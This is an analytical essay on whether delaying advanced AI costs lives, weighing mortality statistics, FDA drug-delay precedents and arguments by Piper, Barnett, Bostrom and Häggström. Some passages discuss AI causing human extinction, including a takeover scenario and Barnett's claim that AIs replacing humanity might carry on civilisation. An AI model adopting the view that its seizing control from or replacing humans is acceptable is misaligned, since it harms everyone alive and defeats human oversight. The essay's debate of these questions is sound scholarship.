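# Deaths from delaying advanced AI, and whether narrow AI could prevent them

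## The argument and the terms it uses

Roughly 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases that become common with age. Artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than today's might speed up medicine enough to prevent many of these deaths. If so, postponing it has a cost of delay, meaning the deaths and other losses that occur because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. Some writers conclude that the world should build advanced AI soon. Others accept these losses because they think a hasty launch could kill far more people than it saved, and possibly everyone. Still others doubt that anyone has to choose, because they think AI systems that do a single job, such as working out the shapes of proteins, can provide most of the medical benefit with little of the danger.

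### How many people die, and of what

Many countries lack full death registers, so agencies estimate the world's deaths from censuses, household surveys and past trends, and their totals differ a little. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), gives 61 million deaths for 2023, or about 167,000 a day. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimates 60.0 million for the same year, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. The United Nations' estimates are higher. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in the regularly updated *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, use UN data to give 63 million for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. That figure is a projection from the UN's 2024 revision, which is still current. Our World in Data expects to update its UN figures next in July 2027, according to its *Death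 rate* (2026).

These totals explain most of the spread in the figures writers cite. AARP's *Top 10 Causes of Death Worldwide* gives WHO's estimate for 2019 as 55.4 million, which is 152,000 a day, and writers still commonly used "150,000" in 2023. The newer "170,000" matches the UN projection for 2024, which is 170,463 a day according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). Single years can mislead. In 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's total reached 68 million, according to NDTV's *Top 10 Leading Causes Of Death* (2024), or 186,000 a day.

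The figure of 100,000 a day is for deaths from ageing. In *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, Aubrey de Grey attributes about two thirds of the 150,000 to 160,000 daily deaths to ageing. De Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns for research against ageing, gets that share by counting every disease of old age as part of ageing, so that "anything that kills older people is death from aging". WHO's list of leading causes of death consists of diseases and does not include ageing. The 100,000 figure is therefore a claim about how to classify deaths as well as a count of them.

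WHO gives these numbers for the seven largest causes in 2023 (the daily figures are simple division):

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Per day, about |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked heart arteries) | 9.5 million | 26,000 |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 19,000 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 10,000 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 7,400 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 5,800 |
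| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 5,500 |
| Cancers of the windpipe, bronchi and lungs | 1.8 million | 4,900 |

The table understates cancer because WHO splits it by organ. In the figures that Our World in Data uses, all cancers together cause 18% of deaths. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death are communicable diseases, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, while in high-income countries nine of the ten are noncommunicable. Ritchie and Mathieu expect annual deaths to continue rising for decades as the world's population ages, so, other things being equal, a year's delay in the 2040s would coincide with more deaths than a year's delay now.

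### The drug-approval precedent

The reasoning about delay is older than modern AI. Until 1962, US drug makers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. That year Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which also required them to prove that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the rule had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that, by his estimate, consumers lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

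Peltzman measured the loss in money, but Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, measured it in deaths. He used a rule that people now use in the AI debate: if a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year, introducing it a year late results in 1,000 deaths. He estimated that new drugs had lowered US mortality by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or about 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. If a country gets new drugs a year late, its mortality is therefore higher by about 2 to 4 per 100,000 every year. In a population of about 200 million, that is 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths a decade.

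Gieringer called his inputs best guesses, and he saw that the rule could overstate the loss, because it assumes that a drug starts saving lives the day it is approved. Drugs for high blood pressure had been available since the 1950s, yet a 1960–62 survey found that only 11.9% of Americans with the condition had it under control. The share passed 45% only after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. Earlier approval alone would have done little for most of those patients. His totals could also understate the loss, because they omit people a drug would have saved from crippling illness, and drugs that no company developed because approval cost too much.

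Gieringer's best-known case concerns timolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta blockers. In 1981 a study showed that it could prevent enough second heart attacks to save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year, and the FDA approved it for that purpose seven months later. Gieringer calculates that those seven months caused 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Counting the delay from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for beta blockers appeared, raises the estimate to 45,000 to 70,000. A column in The Daily Signal puts it at as many as 100,000, based on a claimed benefit of up to 17,000 lives a year. Estimates for a single, well-studied class of drug therefore differ more than twentyfold, depending on when the writer thinks the delay began and how much good the drug does. Gieringer admits in a footnote that doctors could have prescribed an older beta blocker throughout, though few liked to use it for a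 purpose that the FDA had not approved.

Critics of the FDA say such losses attract little notice because journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug that the agency approves, but not the people who die when it holds back a good one. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that in the second case "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". He drew on a calculation later published in full in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). It weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one for each disease, so the right amount of caution depends on how badly off the patients already are. Clinical trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work. The version Tabarrok described put the best allowance at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills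 nearly all patients with advanced disease, and at 1.2% for prostate cancer.

Delaying drug approvals also had considerable benefits. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA had not yet approved it when news of its effects broke, and Gieringer estimates that American approval could have added 10,000 to 19,000 more cases. The 1962 amendments also helped make the randomised controlled trial the standard test of a medicine, according to Science-Based Medicine, a site written by doctors. The delay thus helped produce reliable knowledge of which drugs work, a benefit that a count of lives lost to waiting leaves out.

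### Which deaths count as avoidable

A death is avoidable if something could have prevented or postponed it, but writers on AI use the word for claims of very different strength.

Some deaths are avoidable with existing treatment. About five million children under the age of five died in 2019, and diarrhoeal diseases alone kill around 1,400 young children a day. Our World in Data judges that vaccines, basic medicines, rehydration and care for newborns could prevent a large share of all these deaths. The children lack access to treatment, which faster discovery does not provide, although cheaper or simpler treatments might help.

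Other deaths are avoidable with a treatment that could soon exist. Researchers have a candidate and some evidence for it, but it still has to be tested, approved and manufactured. These deaths include those of Americans who died of second heart attacks in the months before timolol was approved. The cost-of-delay rule fits these cases best, because someone can name the treatment, estimate its effect and say when it will be available.

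The remaining deaths are avoidable only with technology that nobody can yet specify. Most deaths from dementia, and from the general frailty of people in their nineties, seem to be of this kind. But in *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), de Grey claimed that scientists could already list feasible interventions that together would probably cut the risk of death from age-related causes to about the present risk from bacterial infections. If he was right, scientists already knew twenty years ago what research could prevent most deaths from ageing. No such set of therapies has reached patients since, which is some reason to doubt that the list was complete, though de Grey could answer that nobody funded the research.

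Multiplying 170,000 daily deaths by the number of days of delay assumes that every death is avoidable and that the new technology is fully effective from the day it arrives. The result is an upper limit on the number of deaths that earlier arrival could have prevented. The true number depends on what the AI in question can do.

### Kinds of AI

Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as looking for signs of breast cancer in mammograms. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. A familiar example is the large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text. The same model can summarise a patient's records, explain a diagnosis in plain words and write the code to analyse a drug trial.

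Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI could run a research programme on Alzheimer's disease, from choosing hypotheses to designing trials and drafting the application for approval, although people or machines would still have to do the physical work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines it finding ways to regrow the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost and to restore old people to youthful health.

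The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* contrasts AGI, which would automate all domains, with earlier technologies, which automated particular ones. Real systems are harder to classify. A model of proteins is narrow in its subject, yet chemists might use it to design vaccines, industrial enzymes or toxins, so a narrow system can still be dangerous. A general-purpose model can also operate narrow tools, and if they find a drug together, it is hard to say which kind of AI to credit. Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on where the line falls. He also concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances rather than in a single launch.

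### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a deliberate halt to developing or deploying AI above some level of capability. A government might forbid companies to train more capable models, or allow the training but forbid release. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work keeps up, without a full halt. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed to the effective altruism movement (EA) among others, makes the same distinction when it asks for a pause or, failing that, a deliberate slowdown.

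A permanent ban has no end date. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to prohibit advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

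Pacing AI progress can cause a longer delay than pausing it. Suppose that some medical capability is four years away at full speed. A one-year pause moves it to year five, while pacing that cuts the speed of progress by a third moves it to year six. If only the development of new capability halted, people would still use existing systems and find new applications for them. A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* guesses that economic growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI capability froze at its 2027 level. The distinction between developing new capability and using existing systems matters for medicine because hospitals and laboratories can take years to adopt a tool that already exists.

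### From medicines to superintelligence

Bostrom extended the question of delay beyond medicine in a 2003 paper. The paper counted the good of all possible future people and concluded that very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of human extinction. De Grey considered only living people and applied the calculation used for drug delays to ageing. Freethink's *Aubrey de Grey* quotes him as saying that each day by which he brought forward the defeat of ageing would save 110,000 people.

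In 2023 the signatories of an open letter brought the dispute to AI policy by calling for a pause in AI development. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* recounts that they cited a statement by the AI company OpenAI, which had said it might at some point be important to "limit the rate of growth". Such a limit is closer to pacing than to a pause. Some critics objected that terminally ill people could not wait for a moratorium to end.

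Tabarrok's case against the FDA rests partly on an asymmetry between its mistakes. Doctors keep monitoring a drug after approval, so the agency can withdraw a bad one, but a good drug that it rejects is seldom reconsidered. This part of the drug analogy doesn't carry over to superintelligence, because if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw it. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom therefore replaces the regulator with a heart patient who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and asks how much risk people now alive should accept.

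## The case that delay costs lives

Bostrom's heart patient considers a dangerous operation only because waiting is dangerous as well. People who think the world is in the same position usually reason from four premises:

1. Better technology could prevent many of the deaths that now occur.
2. Advanced AI would bring that technology sooner than human researchers would bring it alone.
3. If developers build advanced AI some years later, the technology also arrives later by about that many years.
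4. The people who die in the meantime, and whom the technology would have saved, are a cost of the delay.

Someone can accept all four premises without wanting to rush AI development, and one of the fullest statements of the case comes from a writer who holds that position.

### Piper's account of the stakes

The journalist Kelsey Piper published *The costs of caution* in 2023, during the debate over the proposed pause, because she thought the objection about terminally ill patients deserved full consideration. She wrote that about 150,000 people die each day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could, in some sense, prevent nearly all of those deaths. She added that tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on disease, poverty and similar problems, but every field has useful questions that nobody studies because there are too few people.

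AI that could do all of these people's work would end the shortage. The computing power needed to train such a system could then run a great many copies of it at once. Piper therefore imagined hundreds of millions of AI biomedical researchers, each much more capable than the best humans, and more than a thousand times the present research effort. She argued that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of AI that can do researchers' work.

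A thousand times the effort may not make research a thousand times faster, because a cancer drug trial has to last long enough for doctors to see whether patients live longer. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts a smaller speedup, with decades of progress in biology compressed into several years. Simple algebra shows that even this would be enough to support the argument that delay leads to deaths.

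Suppose AI would make medical research k times as fast. Ordinary research continues during a delay of T years and achieves as much as research with AI would have achieved in T/k years, so the delay postpones a given cure by T × (1 − 1/k) years. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a two-year delay postpones the cure by 1.8 years. If AI only doubles the speed, the same delay postpones it by one year. The one-for-one shift in the third premise is therefore roughly right for any large speed-up, but too long for a small one.

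Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still favoured going slower, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed to her too high. She added in a footnote that most of her hope was that people would slow down and work out how to build such systems safely. She also criticised allies who asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She thought that chatbots would threaten nobody if they were only toys, and that the fears and the hopes both rested on the belief that people may be able to build minds more capable than their own.

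### Barnett's case for people now alive

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same belief. Most of his essay argues against the view that the interests of future generations outweigh everything else, but his positive case concerns the billions of people alive today. He expects AI to bring them faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He focuses on these effects because he thinks people can reliably predict only short-term consequences.

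That principle counts against his own forecast. Barnett observes that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. His prediction that AI will defeat ageing could easily cover as long a period, in a field with less data. Charlie Guthmann made a related complaint in a comment under Barnett's essay, writing that nobody can claim ignorance of the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

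Barnett has a better argument for expecting large benefits. He points out that almost everyone who describes how AI might cause human extinction assumes it would be extraordinarily capable. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Such technology could also repair ageing bodies, so someone who fears AI for this reason can't consistently say it would do little for medicine.

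One reader of the essay accepted that such technology could cure ageing or destroy humanity, but denied that it could do both "just as easily", as Barnett had put it. Curing ageing is a specific goal, the reader argued, whereas an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale. The reader seems right. Barnett's argument helps show what very capable AI could achieve if its developers controlled it, but estimating the chance that they would control it requires separate evidence.

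He also expects the largest gains to come from AI agents that can replace human workers in many kinds of job, because medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He predicts that medical AI alone would not be enough to reverse ageing or cure cancer. If he is right, general-purpose AI would help patients more than a count of researchers suggests. But somebody would also have to build the new industries, so the benefits would be less likely to come all at once.

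Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point, because in that decade "nearly a billion people" would die whom AI might have saved. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly lower the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

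If delaying AI by a year causes deaths, then speeding it up by a year prevents them, and the argument sets no obvious limit on how fast AI should progress. Another commenter, titotal, asked how fast Barnett thought progress should be and what should change to reach that speed. They agreed that societies learn about a technology as it spreads, but noted that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick. Anyone who relies on learning from use therefore has a reason to want progress slow enough to allow it.

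### Working out the number of deaths

The size of the cost depends on four quantities:

deaths from delay = deaths per year × share the technology would prevent × years of delay × chance that development goes well

The last factor is there because AI that killed everyone, or never worked, would have saved none of the people who die during the delay.

Statistics Times lists UN projections of annual deaths, from 64.6 million in 2027 to 74.9 million in 2036. If the technology would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2027, about 130 million people would die during a two-year delay and 696 million during a ten-year delay. Starting in 2027 keeps the totals close to present mortality, though hardly anyone expects a cure for ageing by then.

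The share that AI would prevent is much harder to estimate. De Grey attributes two thirds of deaths to ageing, so a high value is two thirds, which assumes that AI ends ageing and changes nothing else. A low value is 9%, which assumes that AI halves deaths from cancer, the cause of 18% of all deaths. The table uses a 90% chance that development goes well, as an illustration. Halving that chance to 45% would halve every entry.

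| Delay | Share of deaths prevented | Deaths from delay if everyone benefits at once | Deaths from delay with a ten-year roll-out | Of these, during the delay itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Two thirds | 78 million | 85 million | 8 million |
| 2 years | 9% | 11 million | 11 million | 1 million |
| 10 years | Two thirds | 418 million | 454 million | 215 million |
| 10 years | 9% | 56 million | 61 million | 29 million |

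The last two columns allow for the time that treatments take to reach patients. In his comment, Guthmann recalls that a new drug needs at least seven years to win approval, and he estimates that AGI in 2030 would not significantly affect the drugs people take until the early 2040s. For simplicity, the benefit in the table grows evenly from zero to its full size over ten years.

A slow roll-out hardly changes the total number of deaths caused by delay. After a two-year delay, the world stays two years behind where it would have been until the roll-out is complete. In the first row, only 8 million of the 85 million deaths occur during the delay. The others occur over the following ten years, when the treatments reach fewer people than they would have without the delay. With a slow roll-out the total even rises a little, because the UN expects more deaths in later years. Slow trials and cautious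 regulators are therefore a reason to think that the deaths come later, but not that there are fewer of them.

A delay causes fewer deaths if people use the time to prepare. Suppose that during a two-year pause, regulators shorten trials and hospitals get ready for new treatments, so that the roll-out takes eight years instead of ten. The roll-out then finishes on the original date, and the pause causes about half as many deaths as it would have without the preparation. A delay also causes fewer deaths if AI speeds up research only modestly. By the formula given earlier, AI that doubled the speed of research would halve every figure in the table.

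A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. Someone saved from cancer at 80 by a new drug may die of a stroke at 83, whereas someone who lives to see ageing defeated might gain many decades. The gap between the high and low cases is therefore much wider in years of life than the sevenfold gap in the table. Guthmann also doubts the high case because people already know much of the advice that would most improve their health, such as not smoking and not drinking, but fail to follow it. Better advice from AI would not overcome that problem, though AI that kept old bodies healthy regardless of people's habits would.

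### Testing the figure of a billion

Barnett's "nearly a billion" is too high for a ten-year delay that begins soon, even if AI would have prevented every death from every cause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. The UN projection, in which annual deaths rise, gives 696 million for 2027 to 2036, so a billion is too high by about 40%. If the technology were due in 2035 and arrived in 2045, the total would be 793 million. On the projection in Statistics Times, no ten-year total passes a billion until 2054 to 2063.

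The error matters less than it seems, because Barnett uses the figure to judge particular trades between delay and risk. About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu. A 1% chance that AI kills all of them is an expected loss of 82 million lives (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that would lower this risk by one percentage point, and he has a strong case whether the delay would lead to 696 million deaths or the table's 418 million.

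In the low case, where AI would only have halved cancer deaths, a ten-year delay causes 56 million deaths, or 61 million with a gradual roll-out. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation, so the trade Barnett refuses, a ten-year delay for a one-point reduction, would save more lives than it loses. This holds whenever the share of deaths that AI would prevent, multiplied by the chance that development goes well, is below about 12%. Barnett is willing to wait one year for a ten-point reduction, and that trade is worthwhile on any of these assumptions because it saves 820 million lives in expectation and loses at most 65 million.

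The same method gives a general threshold. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so if AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year of delay saves lives overall only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent fewer, a smaller reduction in risk is enough. This calculation counts only people now alive and treats every life as equal, regardless of age. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree on the method and differ only on how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

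### Whether slowing research kills

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and described deaths that result from preventing life-saving AI from existing as "a form of murder". He wrote that AI could save lives "if we let it", and that medicine was in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He said AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

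Andreessen gave no figures for this claim, and no estimate alongside it of how many people AI might kill. A reply in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". A general pause could slow medicine even if nobody wanted it to, which weakens the first objection. The second is fair, because Andreessen considered only the deaths from delay. "Any deceleration" is also too broad. Slower progress in image generators would cause few deaths, and preventing car crashes may not require anything close to superintelligence.

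Murder usually means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose. A legislator who votes for a pause may foresee that some patients who could have lived will die, but does not intend their deaths and may be trying to prevent many more. Governments make a similar choice when they require trials before a drug can be sold, and even fierce critics of the FDA seldom accuse its staff of murder.

A weaker charge is that people who slow AI let patients die. Philosophers usually say that someone kills by starting the process that leads to a death, as a poisoner does, and lets another person die by failing to stop a process already under way, like a passer-by who ignores a drowning child. Most people think killing is worse, though they would still blame the passer-by. They would not blame a chemist who retires early and so never discovers a drug, because the chemist has only failed to provide a benefit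 that nobody was entitled to demand.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Barnett debated which of these descriptions fits an AI pause. He had written that pausing would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people. Another participant objected to the word "harm", arguing that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or the agency that refused to fund it. The objector added that when a sick person dies, most people blame the disease, not whoever has lately slowed the science. The objector accepted that heavy regulation has a "cost" in human lives and noted that Bostrom also writes of costs. But calling it a "harm", the objector said, seemed to make regulators responsible for deaths that disease had caused.

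Barnett replied that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating has harmed the patient if the patient dies. He argued that a government that forbids companies to develop AI also blocks medical progress by force, whereas the retired scientist merely declines to contribute. The objector answered that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using any force, so force cannot be what distinguishes the government from the scientist. Barnett said he didn't see why lawsuits mattered. He wanted to know whether the deaths were a harm that people should try to reduce, and he thought they plainly were.

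Barnett is right that people who forbid others to help are more responsible for what follows than people who just don't help. But his example leaves out most of what makes the AI case hard. In the example, the patient is already on the operating table, the surgeon knows what to do, and the operation endangers nobody else. With advanced AI, nobody has invented the treatment or can say which patients it would save, and the technology might kill people who never agreed to the risk. If the surgeon's equipment had a one-in-twenty chance of blowing up the hospital, a gunman who stopped the operation would be protecting the other patients. Barnett conceded in the same discussion that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low.

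The distinction between killing and letting die may even favour waiting. Developers who launched a system that wiped out humanity would have caused those deaths, while a government that delayed a cure would have let a disease continue. The calculations above give both kinds of death equal weight. Someone who thought a death from AI twice as bad as a death from disease would need only half the reduction in risk, or about 0.4 percentage points, to justify a year's delay, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

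## The case for accepting the cost of delay

Many people who favour waiting would delay AI by a year even if that reduced the risk of extinction by much less than 0.8 percentage points, the reduction that can be needed to justify the delay when only living people are counted. Some of them also count future generations. Others object that nobody has agreed to the gamble, that people want more from the world than extra years of life, or that extinction is irreversible.

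### Future generations

Bostrom's (2003) case for caution begins with an argument for haste. While humanity stays on Earth, energy from other stars that could support people goes to waste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10²³ could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Computers that simulated human minds could support many more. Bostrom assumed that one star could power 10⁴² calculations a second and that a brain performs about 10¹⁷, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

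Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom replied that they have a far stronger reason to make sure that the settlement happens at all. An existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, could prevent it. He claimed that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

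He based this figure on the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years, and a short calculation reproduces it. Let V be the value that a settled civilisation produces each year, L the number of years from now until it must end, T the delay before it starts, and p the chance that an existential catastrophe prevents it. Then:

expected value = (1 − p) × V × (L − T)

If L is one billion years and p is 20%, the expected value with no delay is 0.80 × V × 1 billion. If a delay of T years lowers the risk to 19%, the expected value is 0.81 × V × (1 billion − T). The two are equal when T is about 12 million years, so any shorter delay is worthwhile. This break-even delay falls towards 10 million years, but never below it, if the starting risk is lower, and rises if civilisation could last longer than a billion years.

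V cancels out, so the result depends only on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future, not on whether a second of delay forfeits 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion, which is about one eight-millionth of the 0.8 percentage points required when counting only people alive today.

The result depends on giving lives in the distant future the same weight as lives now. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of future lives, but the figure of 10 million years does not. If a life counts for 1% less for each year further in the future, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% justifies a delay of only about 15 months. At 0.1% a year, it justifies about 12 years. Many philosophers reject such discounting because, at 1% a year, one death today would outweigh about 20,000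 deaths a thousand years from now.

Waiting also has to be safe in other respects. Suppose each year without superintelligence brings a 0.1% chance that nuclear war or a pandemic ends civilisation, and that superintelligence would have removed that danger. Ten years of waiting would then add back about one percentage point of risk.

Bostrom reached a different verdict for the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, sudden extinction would have been a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, because it would have cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. If some living people might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, speed matters as well as safety, because they could die of old age first. In his 2026 paper, he examines this view and leaves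 the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work, so he has not withdrawn the 2003 result.

### Whether AI could carry on civilisation

One of Barnett's two replies to the argument from future generations is that human extinction might not end civilisation. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the stars, but an AI that killed everyone could settle them itself. He argues that an impartial utilitarian should care how well the inhabitants' lives go, not whether they are human. He compares the change to the way new generations gradually replace everyone alive. He agrees that a violent takeover would be terrible for the people it killed, but on this view their deaths would be comparable to deaths from delay and would no longer outweigh everything else.

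This reply succeeds only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. If it would be 99% as good, a takeover would lose 1% of the value of the long-run future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about 100,000 years of delay instead of 10 million. That is still far longer than the years or decades of delay that people usually debate.

Barnett answers that nobody knows whether the AIs' future would be worse or better, and that people who assume it would be worse are favouring their own species. Defenders of caution give several reasons to expect a worse future. An AI civilisation might have no conscious experience, in which case its settling space would be worth no more than leaving space empty. The AIs might also be indifferent to much of what makes lives good, and humans are our only guide to what that is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside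 (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add that intelligence does not guarantee morality, since human sociopaths can understand moral rules and ignore them. Other defenders accept that they are favouring their own species and say that they value human civilisation for its own sake.

The uncertainty does not seem evenly balanced. These AIs would have killed eight billion people against their makers' wishes, which is some evidence that they would treat other conscious beings badly. It is weaker evidence about how well their own lives would go, and a small difference in expected value could decide the argument either way. There is still a utilitarian case for caution after Barnett's reply, but it is much less certain than the case for stopping an asteroid.

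He also replies that very long-run effects should not guide policy, because he trusts only short-term predictions. Defenders of delay answer that extinction is an exception. Nobody can predict how a law passed today will affect the year 3000, but if everyone dies in 2035, no humans will be alive in 3000. The uncertain part of that forecast is whether extinction happens in the next few decades.

His doubt counts more against anyone who is sure that a particular delay would help, because a badly designed pause could let less careful developers take the lead and so raise the risk. Bostrom's sum multiplies any change in risk, up or down, by a billion years. That makes it enormously important how waiting affects safety, but the sum doesn't help anyone estimate the effect.

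### Consent to the risk

Bostrom's heart patient can choose whether to have the operation, but nobody has given the world's eight billion people a similar choice about superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that anyone who wants to build it should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom's 2026 paper never mentions consent, which to him suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

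Bostrom could say that he only worked out what would be good for existing people, and that who should decide is a separate question. Häggström anticipates a similar defence for leaving future generations out of the paper. He replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, especially if a catastrophe might come before the later work does.

A more serious objection is that the dying did not consent to waiting either. Someone with motor neurone disease who would gladly accept the risks of superintelligence has no more say in a pause than a healthy 20-year-old has in a launch. In medical ethics, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to refrain, because only the operation does something to the patient's body. By that reasoning, launching superintelligence requires consent and waiting does not. But a pause forbids other people to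 help, as Barnett argued, and patients can fairly ask who authorised that.

The objection rules out requiring unanimous consent, because if everyone could veto both launching and waiting, the world could do neither. It is weaker against Häggström's proposal, because a world vote could offer both choices to the same people, including the dying. The dying would probably lose, however. By the UN's projection, the deaths expected between 2027 and 2036 equal less than 9% of the number of people now alive, and most of those who will die cannot know it in advance. A majority for launching would be just as hard on those who voted against it, since it would expose them and their children to the danger.

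Häggström also wants the consent to be informed, which is difficult when experts disagree so widely about the danger. No institution could hold such a vote today, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and these answers don't show how many deaths people would accept in exchange for a slowdown.

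### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström's second complaint about the 2026 paper is that most of its analysis concerns how long and how well living people would live. He says most people also care about other things, and he himself cares about future generations. Bostrom did consider concern for other people but, on Häggström's account, concluded that it mostly leaves the balance between the danger and the benefit unchanged, because it makes both more important. If a woman and her brother care about each other, for example, each one's safety matters to both of them, and so does each one's chance of a longer life.

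That reasoning works only for people who are already alive and who care about each other. A grandmother may also care about great-grandchildren who do not exist yet. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a delay would probably mean only that they grew up with somewhat older technology. Suppose people now alive regard the loss of all later generations as, on average, three times as bad as their own deaths. Extinction, which includes their own deaths, is then four times as bad for them as an ordinary death, so a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.2 percentage points, instead of 0.8, to be worthwhile. Unlike Bostrom's 2003 argument, this one counts only the wishes of living people, so someone who thinks merely possible people have no claim on us can still accept it.

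Concern for family can also favour speed, because people want their parents to live and their children never to get leukaemia. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

People may also want to grow old in a society whose work, customs and politics they still understand. Superintelligence could transform all of these within a few years, even if its developers kept control of it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up. But gradual change can satisfy a wish for continuity, and it would be hard to tell a patient with months to live that other people needed time to adjust. On its own, this wish seems to support a modest delay at most.

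It is less clear how much risk people would take for a very long life. Häggström imagines asking the average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He guesses that they would not accept even 1%, though answers would surely vary with age and health. Bostrom noted in 2003 that extra money benefits people less and less once they have met their basic needs, but he saw no clear reason why the same must be true of extra years of healthy life. If each extra year does bring less benefit than the last, people have reason to accept less risk to gain more years.

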